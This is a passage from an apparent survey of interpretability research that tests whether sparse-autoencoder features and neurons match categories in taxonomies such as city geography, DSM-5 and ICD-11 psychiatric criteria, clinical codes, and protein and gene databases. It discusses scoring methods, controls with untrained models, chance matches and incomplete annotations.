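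The cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended answer, and the isolation score is the share that leave the other answers unchanged. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. In Llama 2, averaged over cities and four other types of entity, SAE features scored 48.6 per cent on entities that the researchers had not used to select the features. Swapping the whole activation scored 40.5 per cent. The best method, a form of distributed alignment search (DAS), scored 60.1 per cent. DAS uses the correct answers to train directions in the activations that produce the right swaps.

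The isolation score rewards changing a city's country without changing its continent, even though the country determines the continent. A perfect swap would make the model put Paris in Japan and still in Europe. If a model correctly worked out the continent from the country, both answers would change and its features would score lower. A low score can therefore mean either that the features mix country and continent or that the model stores only the country and infers the continent from it.

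In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) found that a city's country and continent can be separated in GPT-2 small. They used four publicly available SAEs and 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew. For each SAE, they trained a filter to select the features that encode the country. The results below are from one early layer.

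| Units swapped | Country changes | Continent stays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% |

The DAS result shows that this layer has separate directions for country and continent, and none of the SAEs scored close to it. The 71 per cent for neurons may not reflect any separation, because the filter selected 89 per cent of the neurons and so swapped nearly everything. A complete swap would nearly always change the country, and the continent would stay the same whenever the two cities were on the same continent. The best SAE has almost the same pattern of scores. The weakest, the Bloom SAE, also lost information before any swap. GPT-2 small retained only about half of its information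 about the cities when it ran on activations that this SAE had rewritten.

Larger models gave similar results. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran the RAVEL city test on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and concluded that SAE features were no better than neurons. At each method's best layer in Gemma, SAE features scored 72 per cent for continent, compared with 71 for neurons and 85 for DAS. For country, SAE features scored 56 per cent, compared with 57 for swapping the whole activation.

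Newer SAEs still score below supervised methods. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, includes a version of RAVEL with cities and Nobel Prize winners, on which a supervised method scores 0.87. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this version five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 and got an average of 0.706, with a standard deviation of 0.001. An SAE in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.717. Another kind of method, introduced in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), scored below DAS in all six comparisons on the RAVEL city task.

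All of these scores measure sets of features that a filter or probe selected together, so they do not test the label on any one feature. A feature labelled "Asia" could miss half of Asia's cities and still belong to a set that scores well. For the simpler test of a single label, a researcher could run the model on all 3,552 city names in RAVEL, record which ones the feature fires on, and compute its response rate and purity for Asia.

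### Features of the Earth's surface

Some networks, called location encoders, turn a latitude and longitude into a list of numbers, called an Earth embedding, which other programs use to predict things such as temperature or air quality. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three location encoders and gave each feature two scores, one for how alike the places that activate it look and one for how close together they are.

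Some features did well on both, such as one for rainforest in the Amazon basin. Another fired on farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, and a third on a wedding canopy and a dance scene in the Middle East. Betti and colleagues call these features polysemantic because they respond to several visual concepts. The same features could count as region neurons by the standard Goh and colleagues applied to CLIP. Whether they encode one concept or several depends on whether the taxonomy sorts places by appearance or by position.

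Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used embeddings made from satellite images, including Google's AlphaEarth embeddings, which have 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land. They took their taxonomy from 14 published maps of land cover and similar categories, and combined the maps' classes into 20 groups such as water and cropland. They counted a feature as aligned with a class if its AUROC was at least 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a random square from the class activates the feature more than a random square from outside it, with ties counting as half.

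Of the 672 SAE features that distinguished any class, 88 per cent aligned with at most one group, while the original 64 dimensions aligned with a median of 12 groups each. This is not strong evidence that the features are specific, because 80 per cent of them aligned with no group and only 8 per cent with exactly one. Benson and colleagues also trained a control SAE with random, fixed feature directions, and 89 per cent of its features aligned with at most one group.

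The explanation is that SAE features rarely fire. Suppose a feature fires on a share r of a class and never outside it. Its AUROC is

r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2,

so it needs r of at least 0.30 to reach 0.65. The average feature fires on only 1.6 per cent of all squares. A feature that fired on a fifth of the world's forest and on nothing else would have perfect purity and still align with no group. The count therefore rewards features for being silent, whether or not the SAE has learned anything. The trained SAE did do slightly better than the control on the number of map classes that some feature matched, 140 compared with 129 at a lower threshold of 0.60. It also rebuilt the embeddings far more accurately, leaving 2.7 per cent of their variance unexplained, compared with 22 per cent.

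Benson and colleagues then looked at three features that fire mainly on trees and shrubs. For one of them, 80 per cent of the 2,000 patches of land where it was most active had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91 per cent had a subarctic or continental climate. Each feature is active mainly in one part of the world, and neighbouring places tend to share a climate, so the features could represent either kinds of forest or regions. When the researchers divided forest patches into random compact areas of the same size, these areas matched the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did.

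The same control would also work for CLIP's region neurons, because neighbouring countries also tend to share languages, wildlife and building styles. A tester could compare "East Africa" with many random groups of 18 neighbouring African countries. If a large share of these groups fit the neuron's firings as well as the UN's subregion does, the neuron responds to somewhere in Africa, but the evidence does not support the UN's boundary.

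## CLIP's mental illness neuron and the diagnostic manuals

A tester could use the psychiatric manuals to check the label of another CLIP neuron, although the manuals contain diagnostic criteria rather than lists of members. Goh and colleagues call it the "mental illness" neuron, putting the name in quotation marks, and think it represents a broad category of mental states rather than one emotion.

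### What the neuron responds to

The neuron fires on images of many words, including names of unpleasant states ("depression", "anxiety", "lonely", "stressed"), words related to diagnosis and treatment ("disorder", "psychology", "therapy"), and insults ("insane", "psycho"). It fires more weakly on pictures of drugs, on faces that look sad or stressed, and on the names of negative emotions.

Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, made the same kind of conditional-probability plot for this neuron as for the East Africa neuron. Cammarata again sorted the images without seeing their activations, but chose the categories with the team's hypothesis in mind. The strongest activations all came from categories related to mental illness or low states of mind. Ordinary negative emotions such as sadness activated the neuron at low to middle levels, so the best label may again depend on the threshold.

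Exercise, sport and music events produce the most negative values. ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so the rest of the network receives the same value from this neuron for a football match as for a picture that leaves it at exactly zero. The negative values are still a clue to what the neuron measures. Sport and concerts are roughly the opposite of low mood, which could explain why they inhibit the neuron. If it were a detector of clinical words, the inhibition would be unexplained.

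CLIP also uses the neuron to match pictures with captions about feelings. The team worked out which image neurons contribute most to captions such as "I feel stressed", and the mental illness neuron contributed to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". They suggest that it helps CLIP distinguish healthy from unhealthy versions of an emotion.

At least four labels could explain part of this evidence: mental disorder as the manuals define it, low mood, the clinical vocabulary of mental health, and stigma (insults and stereotypes about mental illness). None explains all of it, because therapy is not a disorder, "psycho" is not a mood, a sad face contains no clinical vocabulary, and "psychology" is not an insult. The strict category claim therefore fails for all four labels if every activation above zero counts as firing. It is unclear which label fits best, or whether one of them would hold at a higher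 threshold. A label such as "anything to do with mental distress" would cover the whole list but be too vague to test.

If "low mood" is a better label for the neuron than "mental illness", someone who used the neuron to find pictures about mental disorders would mostly find pictures of sad people.

### How the manuals define a disorder

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the DSM, now in its fifth edition, and the World Health Organization publishes the ICD, now in its eleventh. The ICD covers all of medicine and has a chapter on mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders. Both manuals are is-a trees down to the level of single disorders, so panic disorder, for example, is a kind of anxiety disorder. Segal, Tiego and colleagues describe the criteria for each disorder as checklists of symptoms and signs based on expert consensus rather than biological mechanisms, in *Embracing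 variability in the search for biological mechanisms of psychiatric illness*.

DSM-5 usually states how many symptoms a diagnosis requires and how long they must last. ICD-11 more often describes a disorder's essential features and lets the clinician weigh them, so a tester can more easily turn DSM-5 entries into exact rules. The manuals also classify some disorders differently. DSM-5 puts tic disorders, such as Tourette's, among the neurodevelopmental disorders, while ICD-11 puts them under diseases of the nervous system and cross-lists them in the mental disorders chapter.

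### 227 ways to have major depression

*Depression sum-scores don’t add up* lists the nine DSM-5 symptoms of major depression:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a change in weight or appetite
4. insomnia or sleeping too much
5. agitation or slowed movement
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or guilt
8. trouble concentrating or deciding
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

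A diagnosis requires at least five of these symptoms during the same two weeks, including at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause distress or impairment, among other conditions.

The number of ways to choose five or more symptoms from nine is

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256.

Some of these 256 combinations contain neither core symptom, only five (21 combinations), six (7) or all seven (1) of the other symptoms. Excluding these 29 leaves 227 qualifying combinations, the figure that *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* gives. According to *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, Zimmerman and colleagues found 170 of the 227 in a sample of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients.

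Two patients in this category can have very different symptoms. One may have symptoms 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the other symptoms 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9. They share only symptom 4, sleep disturbance, and if one has insomnia while the other sleeps too much, they have no complaint in common.

A unit that detects a single symptom can therefore seem to detect the disorder. Depressed mood appears in 163 of the 227 combinations, so a unit that responds only to depressed mood would fire on 72 per cent of them. It would miss the 64 combinations in which the patient has lost interest but does not have depressed mood. A unit that responds to either core symptom would fire on all 227. It would also fire on 157 combinations that include a core symptom but have fewer than five symptoms, so its purity would be 59 per cent if every combination were equally common.

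The rule also gives close negatives, which are symptom combinations that fail only one requirement. There are 91 with a core symptom but only four symptoms in total, and 29 with five or more symptoms but no core symptom.

ICD-11 adds hopelessness as a tenth symptom and also requires five, including at least one of the same two core symptoms. The same arithmetic gives 638 − 93 = 545 combinations. A person with low mood, hopelessness and three other symptoms qualifies under ICD-11 but has only four symptoms on the DSM list.

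These counts treat "insomnia or sleeping too much" as one symptom. Splitting such alternatives gives much higher numbers. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* reports roughly 1,000 combinations, a count that Segal and colleagues cite gives 16,400, and *Profile Generators* (Kutil, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,376,583,579. Kutil and colleagues' method gives only 371 combinations for schizophrenia and 7 for speech sound disorder. If every combination had the same chance of being chosen as a test case for "mental disorder", almost every case would be depression, so anyone sampling test cases should pick the disorder first and then the combination.

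### A test for the CLIP neuron

No one appears to have published a comparison of this neuron, or any other unit, with the categories in DSM-5 or ICD-11. The test described here has been designed but not run.

CLIP's image network takes single pictures, and a picture cannot show that someone has had five symptoms for two weeks. Most of what the manuals contain therefore cannot be tested this way, but the tester can give the network images of the disorders' written names. Many of these names include the word "disorder", which activates the neuron by itself. The tester should use everyday names without it, such as "dyslexia", "Tourette" and "bulimia", and add phrases such as "blood clotting disorder" as close negatives. For "depression", the negatives should include phrases such as "tropical depression" and "the Great Depression".

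The four labels make different predictions about inputs that have only one of the relevant properties.

| Input | Mental disorder | Low mood | Clinical vocabulary | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "dyslexia" | yes | no | no | no |
| A mourner at a funeral, with no writing | no | yes | no | no |
| The word "psychotherapist" | no | no | yes | no |
| The word "lunatic" | no | no | no | yes |

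Dyslexia is the everyday name for a form of specific learning disorder, which is in both manuals and does not involve sadness. Tic disorders would also work, but a neuron's failure to fire on "Tourette" could also reflect where ICD-11 primarily classifies them. Grief at a funeral is the reverse case because it involves sadness without a disorder. The third row assumes that "clinical vocabulary" means the language of mental health care. The tester should set a word list in advance, because "dyslexia" could otherwise count as clinical vocabulary.

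Each row needs many examples, and the tester should set the thresholds beforehand, as for the region neurons. The tester also has to check that CLIP recognises each word, for instance by seeing whether it matches an image of the word "dyslexia" with a caption about difficulty in reading. If CLIP does not recognise a word, the neuron's failure to fire on it is little evidence of what the neuron encodes.

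The neuron already responds to "therapy" and "psycho", so it will probably fire on the last two rows at some threshold. The first row is the most informative. If the neuron fires on "psychotherapist" and "lunatic" but not on "dyslexia", the label "mental disorder" is wrong because it includes a word that doesn't make the neuron fire and excludes two that do.

The tester could then extend the first row to names from every chapter of DSM-5, including the chapters on sleep, eating, dementia and personality, and report the node coverage for each chapter. A neuron that fires only on names from the chapters on depression and anxiety would need a narrower label than "mental disorder".

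### Written cases for language models

A feature in a language model allows a fuller test because a written case can include durations and exclusions. The tester can independently vary whether the person meets the criteria for a disorder, whether the person is sad, and whether the text contains clinical words, which gives eight kinds of case. One kind describes, without clinical words, a man who has had tics since childhood and is in good spirits. Another describes a woman who lost her husband two weeks ago, misses him, and mentions that her sister is a psychiatrist.

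Each of the labels "disorder", "low mood" and "clinical vocabulary" predicts firing on four of the eight kinds, and any two of the labels disagree on four. A feature that follows one label exactly therefore scores 1 for that label and has a response rate and purity of 50 per cent for the others. A feature that fires whenever at least one of the three properties is present would fire on seven kinds, giving all three labels a response rate of 100 per cent and a purity of 57 per cent (4/7). Such a tie would suggest that all three labels are too narrow. Including insults as a fourth property would add the stigma label and double the number of kinds to 16.

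Kutil and colleagues give a way to generate the members. They rewrite DSM-5 criteria as short lists that a program expands into every valid combination. For a set of symptoms followed by a number k, the program generates every subset with at least k symptoms. Another kind of list groups alternatives, such as insomnia and sleeping too much, that count only once towards the required number. The program then combines each result for one criterion with each result for the others. They did this to measure how similar disorders are, but a tester could draw combinations from the same lists and have a language model write a case around each.

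*MENTALBENCH* (2026) shows how to write the close negatives. The project turned DSM-5 criteria and the rules for telling disorders apart into a graph of 23 disorders, which a psychiatrist checked, and generated 24,750 cases from it. Some cases include the fact that decides between two disorders, while others leave it out so that the evidence fits both. For schizoaffective disorder and major depression, for example, that fact is whether psychotic symptoms lasted at least two weeks on their own.

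The benchmark tests language models' answers, not their internal units. Its cases could also test a feature labelled "schizoaffective disorder", which should respond differently when the deciding fact in a case rules that disorder out. The models did well on plain questions about DSM-5 but had trouble with disorders whose symptoms overlap. If a model cannot apply the boundary between two disorders, it may have no feature that matches that boundary.

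Written cases about grief need care because both systems now include prolonged grief disorder. ICD-11 requires at least six months of persistent grief, while the 2022 revision of DSM-5 requires twelve months for adults. The tester can use grief two weeks after a death as a clear example of something that is not a mental illness, and leave severe grief at nine months out of the main score.

### When experts dispute the boundaries

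Many researchers doubt that the manuals divide mental illness in the right places, so a mismatch between a label and a manual might mean that the manual is wrong, not the label. Fried, in *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026), compares disorders with biological species. A giraffe's long neck requires a strong heart, so the two traits occur together. Symptoms cluster for similar reasons, as when bad sleep leads to poor concentration. These links don't always hold, so the clusters have blurred edges. On this view, people impose diagnoses on the clusters rather than discovering them, and different purposes may call for different classifications. Fried compares DSM categories with "fish", a group based largely on superficial resemblance.

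The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) is an alternative that replaces separate disorders with dimensions at several levels. Segal and colleagues give the example of social anxiety and phobias, which belong to a "fear" dimension. Fear and distress both belong to a broader "internalizing" dimension. They also warn that the results of such data-driven approaches can depend heavily on researchers' analytic choices, so HiTOP is not a neutral standard either.

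The DSM categories overlap. Segal and colleagues report that 37 per cent of DSM-5 symptoms belong to more than one disorder, and *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* reports that around 45 per cent of diagnosed patients meet the criteria for more than one category. A real patient with an anxiety disorder may therefore be a poor negative example for depression. Written cases avoid this problem because the tester can describe someone who has the anxiety disorder and clearly does not have depression.

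The deeper objection is much weaker when the label names the disputed standard. If a researcher labels a feature "DSM-5 major depressive disorder", the manual's criteria determine which cases the label covers, whether or not the disorder is a real division in nature. A feature that misses the 64 symptom combinations without depressed mood is then mislabeled, though "depression" in the everyday sense could still fit. Goh and colleagues never claimed that their neuron follows a manual, so failing this test would rule out only a clinical reading of "mental illness".

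The dispute also suggests testing whether a unit follows a category or a dimension. Suppose a feature's activation rises steadily with the number of depressive symptoms in a case. With a threshold set between four and five symptoms, the feature fires on all 227 combinations that qualify for the diagnosis, and on 29 that don't because they lack a core symptom. Its purity is then 89 per cent (227/256) if all combinations are equally common. A tester who reported only these scores might conclude that the feature encodes the DSM category. Plotting activation against the number of symptoms would reveal the difference, since activation should jump at five symptoms if the feature follows the DSM rule and rise steadily if it tracks severity.

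HiTOP can also supply a replacement label. A feature that fires on depression, panic and phobias but not on schizophrenia or dyslexia does not encode mental disorder, but it might encode HiTOP's internalizing dimension. The tester would have to check the new label on new cases, as with a feature that fires on whales and sharks.

### Features linked to clinical codes

Researchers have connected learned features with ICD codes, but mostly by asking which codes a feature helps to predict. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, studied a language model that assigns codes to hospital notes. They trained SAEs on its representations of words and linked each feature to codes by removing it. If f is the feature's activation on a word, h its direction and x the model's representation of the word, the edited representation is

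x − f · h.

The codes whose predicted probabilities fall most after this edit are the ones they link to the feature.

They observed that words related to depression activate one particular feature. They write that removing a depression feature should lower the probability of depressive disorders and barely affect that of postoperative wound infection, but they offer this as an illustration of the method, not a result. Across the whole test, removing features from the words most relevant to a prediction lowered the probability of the top code by 0.837 on average and changed the probabilities of all other codes by a total of 2.57. When they removed the entire words, the corresponding figures were 0.834 and 2.64. Removing features was therefore only slightly more selective than removing whole words.

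In another experiment, Wu and colleagues set one feature at a time to a high value and gave the model no text. With one type of SAE, 928 features were enough to switch on 3,449 codes, nearly four codes per feature. They infer that the features probably represent broader concepts than single codes. The number of codes per feature is weak evidence for this on its own, since 768 features from a random encoder switched on 3,681 codes. A more direct test would use the ICD's tree. If a feature stands for a broader medical concept, the codes it switches on should have a low common ancestor and fill most of the branch below it.

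In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used ICD codes to define the future diagnoses that features might predict. They trained SAEs on representations of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, producing 4,285 features. They merged 16,553 ICD codes into 1,692 broader conditions, chose 141 of these, and tested whether each feature predicted a first diagnosis one to four years after the scan. Of the features, 397 predicted at least one condition. A feature labelled "cirrhotic liver morphology and varices" predicted 39 conditions, including liver cancer. Cirrhosis often precedes liver cancer, so this result does not mean that the feature encodes the cancer.

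A language model wrote each label by comparing 20 patients who strongly activated a feature with 20 who activated it barely or not at all. To check a label, Holland and colleagues had a language model use it to sort 40 new patients, half from each group. They counted the label as interpretable if the model sorted at least 75 per cent of the patients correctly. Among features that predicted a disease, 88.6 per cent of those from reports and 52.5 per cent of those from scans had interpretable labels.

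Guessing would get 30 or more of the 40 right only once or twice in 1,000 attempts, so the labels that pass contain information. But most patients who don't activate a cirrhosis feature probably have healthy livers, so the label "liver disease" might pass as easily as "cirrhosis". Holland and colleagues suggest that future work use comparisons with clinically similar patients who don't activate the feature. ICD codes could identify those patients, such as people with hepatitis but no cirrhosis. The codes could also identify patients with a cirrhosis diagnosis, so that a tester could measure how many of them activate the feature. Some mismatches would be errors in the records, because hospitals sometimes enter the wrong code, enter it late or omit it. A clinician would have to check those patients' notes before the tester counted them against the label.

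## Protein and gene features checked against curated databases

Protein databases mark individual positions in a molecule, unlike diagnosis codes, which apply to a whole patient, so a tester can check whether a feature fires where it should. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that biologists write as a string with one letter per amino acid. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in millions of these strings. For each position, called a residue, the model produces a list of numbers, which an SAE can turn into features. Swiss-Prot, the manually curated part of the UniProt database, records what biologists know about particular stretches of each protein. Some annotations mark a single residue that takes part in a chemical reaction, while others mark a domain, a section with its own structure or function that may be hundreds of residues long.

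### Features narrower than the annotation

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, compared SAE features with Swiss-Prot annotations. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each layer of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has six layers of 320 neurons. They then ran 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins through the model and compared each feature's firings with 433 annotated concepts, such as disulfide bonds, zinc fingers and kinase domains.

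Ordinary F1 penalises features that are narrower than the annotation. One feature fires on two positions in the main domain of tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It fires in all 45 of these domains in the test and nowhere else, so its purity is perfect. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, so the response rate is only 0.011 and F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore continued to count purity by residue but counted the response rate by domain:

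response rate = domains with at least one correct firing / all domains.

With this change, the feature's response rate and F1 both rise to 1.

The adjusted score supports the claim that the feature fires somewhere in every tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else, but not that it fires on the whole domain. The best label for this feature would name the two positions. A high adjusted response rate is also easy to get. A feature that fired on 1 per cent of residues at random would hit about 95 per cent of domains that are 300 residues long, but its purity would be low. Simon and Zou required an F1 above 0.5 for a match, which the random feature could reach only if the domain made up about a third of all residues in the data.

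The 0.5 threshold allows some labels that are too narrow. Three features match the barrel-shaped domain of TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to take in nutrients, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first responds specifically to this domain, but the other two also respond to other barrel-shaped proteins. If they fire in every TonB-dependent receptor, their purity is about 66 and 44 per cent. The broader category, "beta barrel", is probably a better label for those two.

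### A scrambled model as a control

At most 46 neurons in any layer matched a concept, and the neurons covered 15 concepts. The SAEs produced up to 2,548 matches in a layer and covered up to 143 concepts, partly because each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. The proportions are closer. The 46 neurons are 14 per cent of their layer, and Simon and Zou report that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20 per cent of features. (The 2,548 matches would equal 25 per cent of the layer's features, but they may include several matches for the same feature.) A larger dictionary also has more chances to cover each concept, so a fair control needs the same number of features as the SAE.

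Simon and Zou built a control network by shuffling the values within each of the model's weight matrices. This preserved the network's size and range of weights but removed what it had learned. SAEs trained on the scrambled network had no features that matched Swiss-Prot concepts, but they had hundreds that matched individual kinds of amino acid. The amino acid at each position strongly affects the activations there even in a scrambled network, so an SAE can recover it. A feature for the amino acid glycine can therefore be very accurate without showing that the model has learned anything about glycine. A feature for a zinc finger is better evidence of learning, because the SAEs trained on the scrambled network had none.

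Similar controls in ordinary language models give less clear results. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised models often get about the same scores for automatically written labels as SAEs trained on trained ones. In a *SAEBench* comparison on a model with a billion parameters, the trained model's SAEs did much better than the random model's on most tests that use known categories, but only slightly better on automatically written labels. A simple classifier recognised the test categories with 84 per cent accuracy from the random model's activations, compared with 94 per cent from the trained model's.

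This may be because many labels for text features describe single words, and even a random network preserves information about them. Most Swiss-Prot concepts depend on the arrangement of many residues, so the network has to combine information from different positions to detect them.

### Chance matches among millions of pairs

Comparing 10,240 features with 433 concepts gives about 4.4 million pairs, and Simon and Zou tried five firing thresholds for each. With so many attempts, some pairs will match by luck. If an unrelated feature and concept had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching an F1 of 0.5, the comparison would produce about 443 false matches.

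Held-out data removes nearly all of these false matches. Simon and Zou split the proteins into two halves and counted a match only if its F1 was above 0.5 in both. In the example, each of the 443 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of recurring in the second half, so the expected number remaining is 0.04. The second half also gives a fairer score for the matches that remain. The highest F1 among 10,240 features on the first half is usually due partly to luck, so it tends to be too high.

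This calculation assumes the halves are independent, but many proteins are closely related and have similar sequences. If members of one family fall in both halves, a feature that responds to a peculiarity of that family could match the family's annotation in both. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, reduced this problem by grouping Swiss-Prot proteins by sequence similarity and sampling at most one from each group.

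Held-out data cannot replace the untrained control. A glycine feature from a scrambled network would also match glycine in new proteins, because the match is not due to chance. The control shows that the match does not depend on anything the model learned.

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) used both safeguards in *RumiFold*. RumiFold is a general-purpose language model that they trained to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins and to answer questions about them. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the stored values that the model reads when it answers. They compared these features with 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins, about 152 million pairs in total. A feature received a label only if it predicted the concept in held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did.

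By this rule, 13.7 per cent of live features (those that fire at all) in the trained dictionary received a label, compared with 1.1 per cent in the untrained one. If spurious labels occur at that same 1.1 per cent rate in the trained dictionary, they make up about 8 per cent of its labels.

An untrained dictionary may be too weak a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised only part of the SAE, either the feature directions or the activation patterns. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a few features had to identify a known concept. Benson and colleagues trained a control of this kind on satellite embeddings, an SAE with random directions, and it also came close to the fully trained SAE on several measures. The 1.1 per cent for RumiFold might be higher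 with such a control.

### Labelled features and covered concepts

RumiFold receives each protein as a list of numbers from another protein model, ESM-C. Lu and colleagues trained an SAE on this input too and counted how many annotated concepts had a dedicated feature.

| SAE trained on | Features labelled | Domains, repeats and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
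| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before training on function | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold after training on function | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

A larger share of ESM-C's features have labels, but RumiFold's features cover more of the functional-site concepts. Most of ESM-C's labelled features respond to protein families, so they raise that share without covering additional sites. Researchers who report only the share would wrongly rank ESM-C above RumiFold on dictionary coverage of functional sites.

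Most labelled RumiFold features respond to a protein family or domain and fire on only a few residues of each member, much like the recombinase feature. About one in 100 responds to a particular kind of residue, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 0.96) or the cysteines in disulfide bonds (F1 0.75).

Dictionary coverage also varies with model size and SAE type. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) repeated Simon and Zou's test with 476 concepts. An ESM-2 model with 3 billion parameters had features for 233 of them (49 per cent), including about three quarters of the domains but only five or six of the 37 short motifs. The 8-million-parameter model from Simon and Zou's test had features for 72 or 95 concepts, depending on the SAE type. Simon and Zou had found features for up to 143 concepts in that model with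 another type of SAE, so a concept without a feature in one dictionary may have one in another.

### Gene features and regulation

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined Geneformer, a model that takes a list of the active genes in a single cell, ranked by activity. SAEs on its 18 layers produced 82,525 live features. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested whether they overlapped with any gene group in five databases more than expected by chance. The groups include genes in the same pathway, genes whose proteins interact, and genes controlled by the same transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on or off. Of the live features, 43,241 (52.4 per cent) had at least one significant overlap.

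This standard is much weaker than an F1 above 0.5. Suppose a pathway contains 100 of 10,000 genes, and five of a feature's top 20 genes belong to it. An overlap this large would occur by chance about once in 800,000 times, so it is highly significant, but three quarters of the feature's top genes lie outside the pathway. The 52.4 per cent therefore does not show that Geneformer's features fit their categories better than RumiFold's do.

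Kendiukhov corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 × k/m.

This limits the expected share of accepted results that are false to about 5 per cent. The limit applies to pairs of features and gene groups, not to features. The atlas has 336,067 accepted pairs, so about 16,800 could be false if the correction covered all of them together. A feature counts as annotated if it has at least one accepted pair, so in the worst case 39 per cent of the annotated features could have only a false pair. The real share is probably much lower, since annotated features have nearly eight accepted pairs on average.

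The atlas has no untrained control for the annotation rate. A control would be especially useful because the rate is highest (58.6 per cent) in the first layer, which is closest to the input. Related genes often have similar activity, so a scrambled model might also group some of them.

Kendiukhov then tested the features against experiments in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time. If a feature represents the effects of a transcription factor, suppressing that factor should change the feature. Suppression changed at least one feature for 92 of 100 genes. But the changed features matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2 per cent). If each factor had a 5 per cent chance of a false match, we would expect two or three matches by luck. SAEs trained on cells from several tissues produced matches for 5 of the 48 factors, none of them among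 the original three, which also suggests that the matches were luck.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control which. The evidence is limited because the experiment used only 20 cells for each suppressed gene and the database of known targets is incomplete. Still, it shows a problem with labels taken from lists of targets. Genes with the same controller tend to be active together, so a feature can match a list by representing shared activity, without representing control. A match therefore doesn't test the causal claim in the label "targets of this factor".

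### When the database is incomplete

A protein that isn't annotated with a function may still have it, because databases record only what biologists have established or inferred so far. *Phylogenetic Profiling*, a paper on predicting protein function, calls this the open-world assumption and warns that treating missing annotations as negatives biases the results. *Mining GO Annotations for Improving Annotation Consistency* estimated in 2012 that 64 per cent of proteins had incomplete molecular function annotations in the Gene Ontology, a standard hierarchy of terms. It counted an annotation as incomplete if it used a general term with more than ten narrower terms below it. A leading database of short motifs held only about 350 in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

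Missing entries can make a true label look false. Suppose that a unit fires on every member of a category and on nothing else, but annotators have marked only a share c of the members. The test counts the unit's other firings as errors, so

measured purity = c, and measured F1 = 2c / (1 + c).

A perfect unit has an F1 of 0.67 if half the members have annotations. If only 30 per cent do, its F1 is 0.46 and it fails Simon and Zou's test.

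Lu and colleagues therefore call their scores lower bounds. This is true of purity, but the measured response rate can be too high or too low. Annotators know most about well-studied proteins, so a feature that fires only on members resembling those proteins would have a high measured response rate even if it missed most unannotated members.

Simon and Zou found that some apparent errors were gaps in Swiss-Prot. One feature activates on a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the annotation in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in the remaining protein. They found a similar gap with a feature for the peptidase S1 domain.

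In an open review on PREreview, a reviewer asked why the Nudix protein had no annotation and whether a standard search for similar sequences would have supplied one. If it would have, the feature gave biologists no new information. The result would still support the label, because the InterPro entry is evidence independent of the feature.

Researchers could excuse any false firing by saying the database is incomplete, just as they could defend an image label by switching to a different taxonomy. A fair check would use a second database to look up the unannotated proteins that activate the feature and an equal number that don't. If the motif appears in 80 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second, most of the apparent false firings were correct. If it is equally common in both, missing annotations don't explain the false firings.

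Laboratory experiments can provide evidence from outside the databases. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features labelled from annotations with measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced a labelled feature at more positions. Such independent evidence matters even more for methods such as *ProtSAE* (2025), which uses annotations to train the SAE.

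### Features without a match

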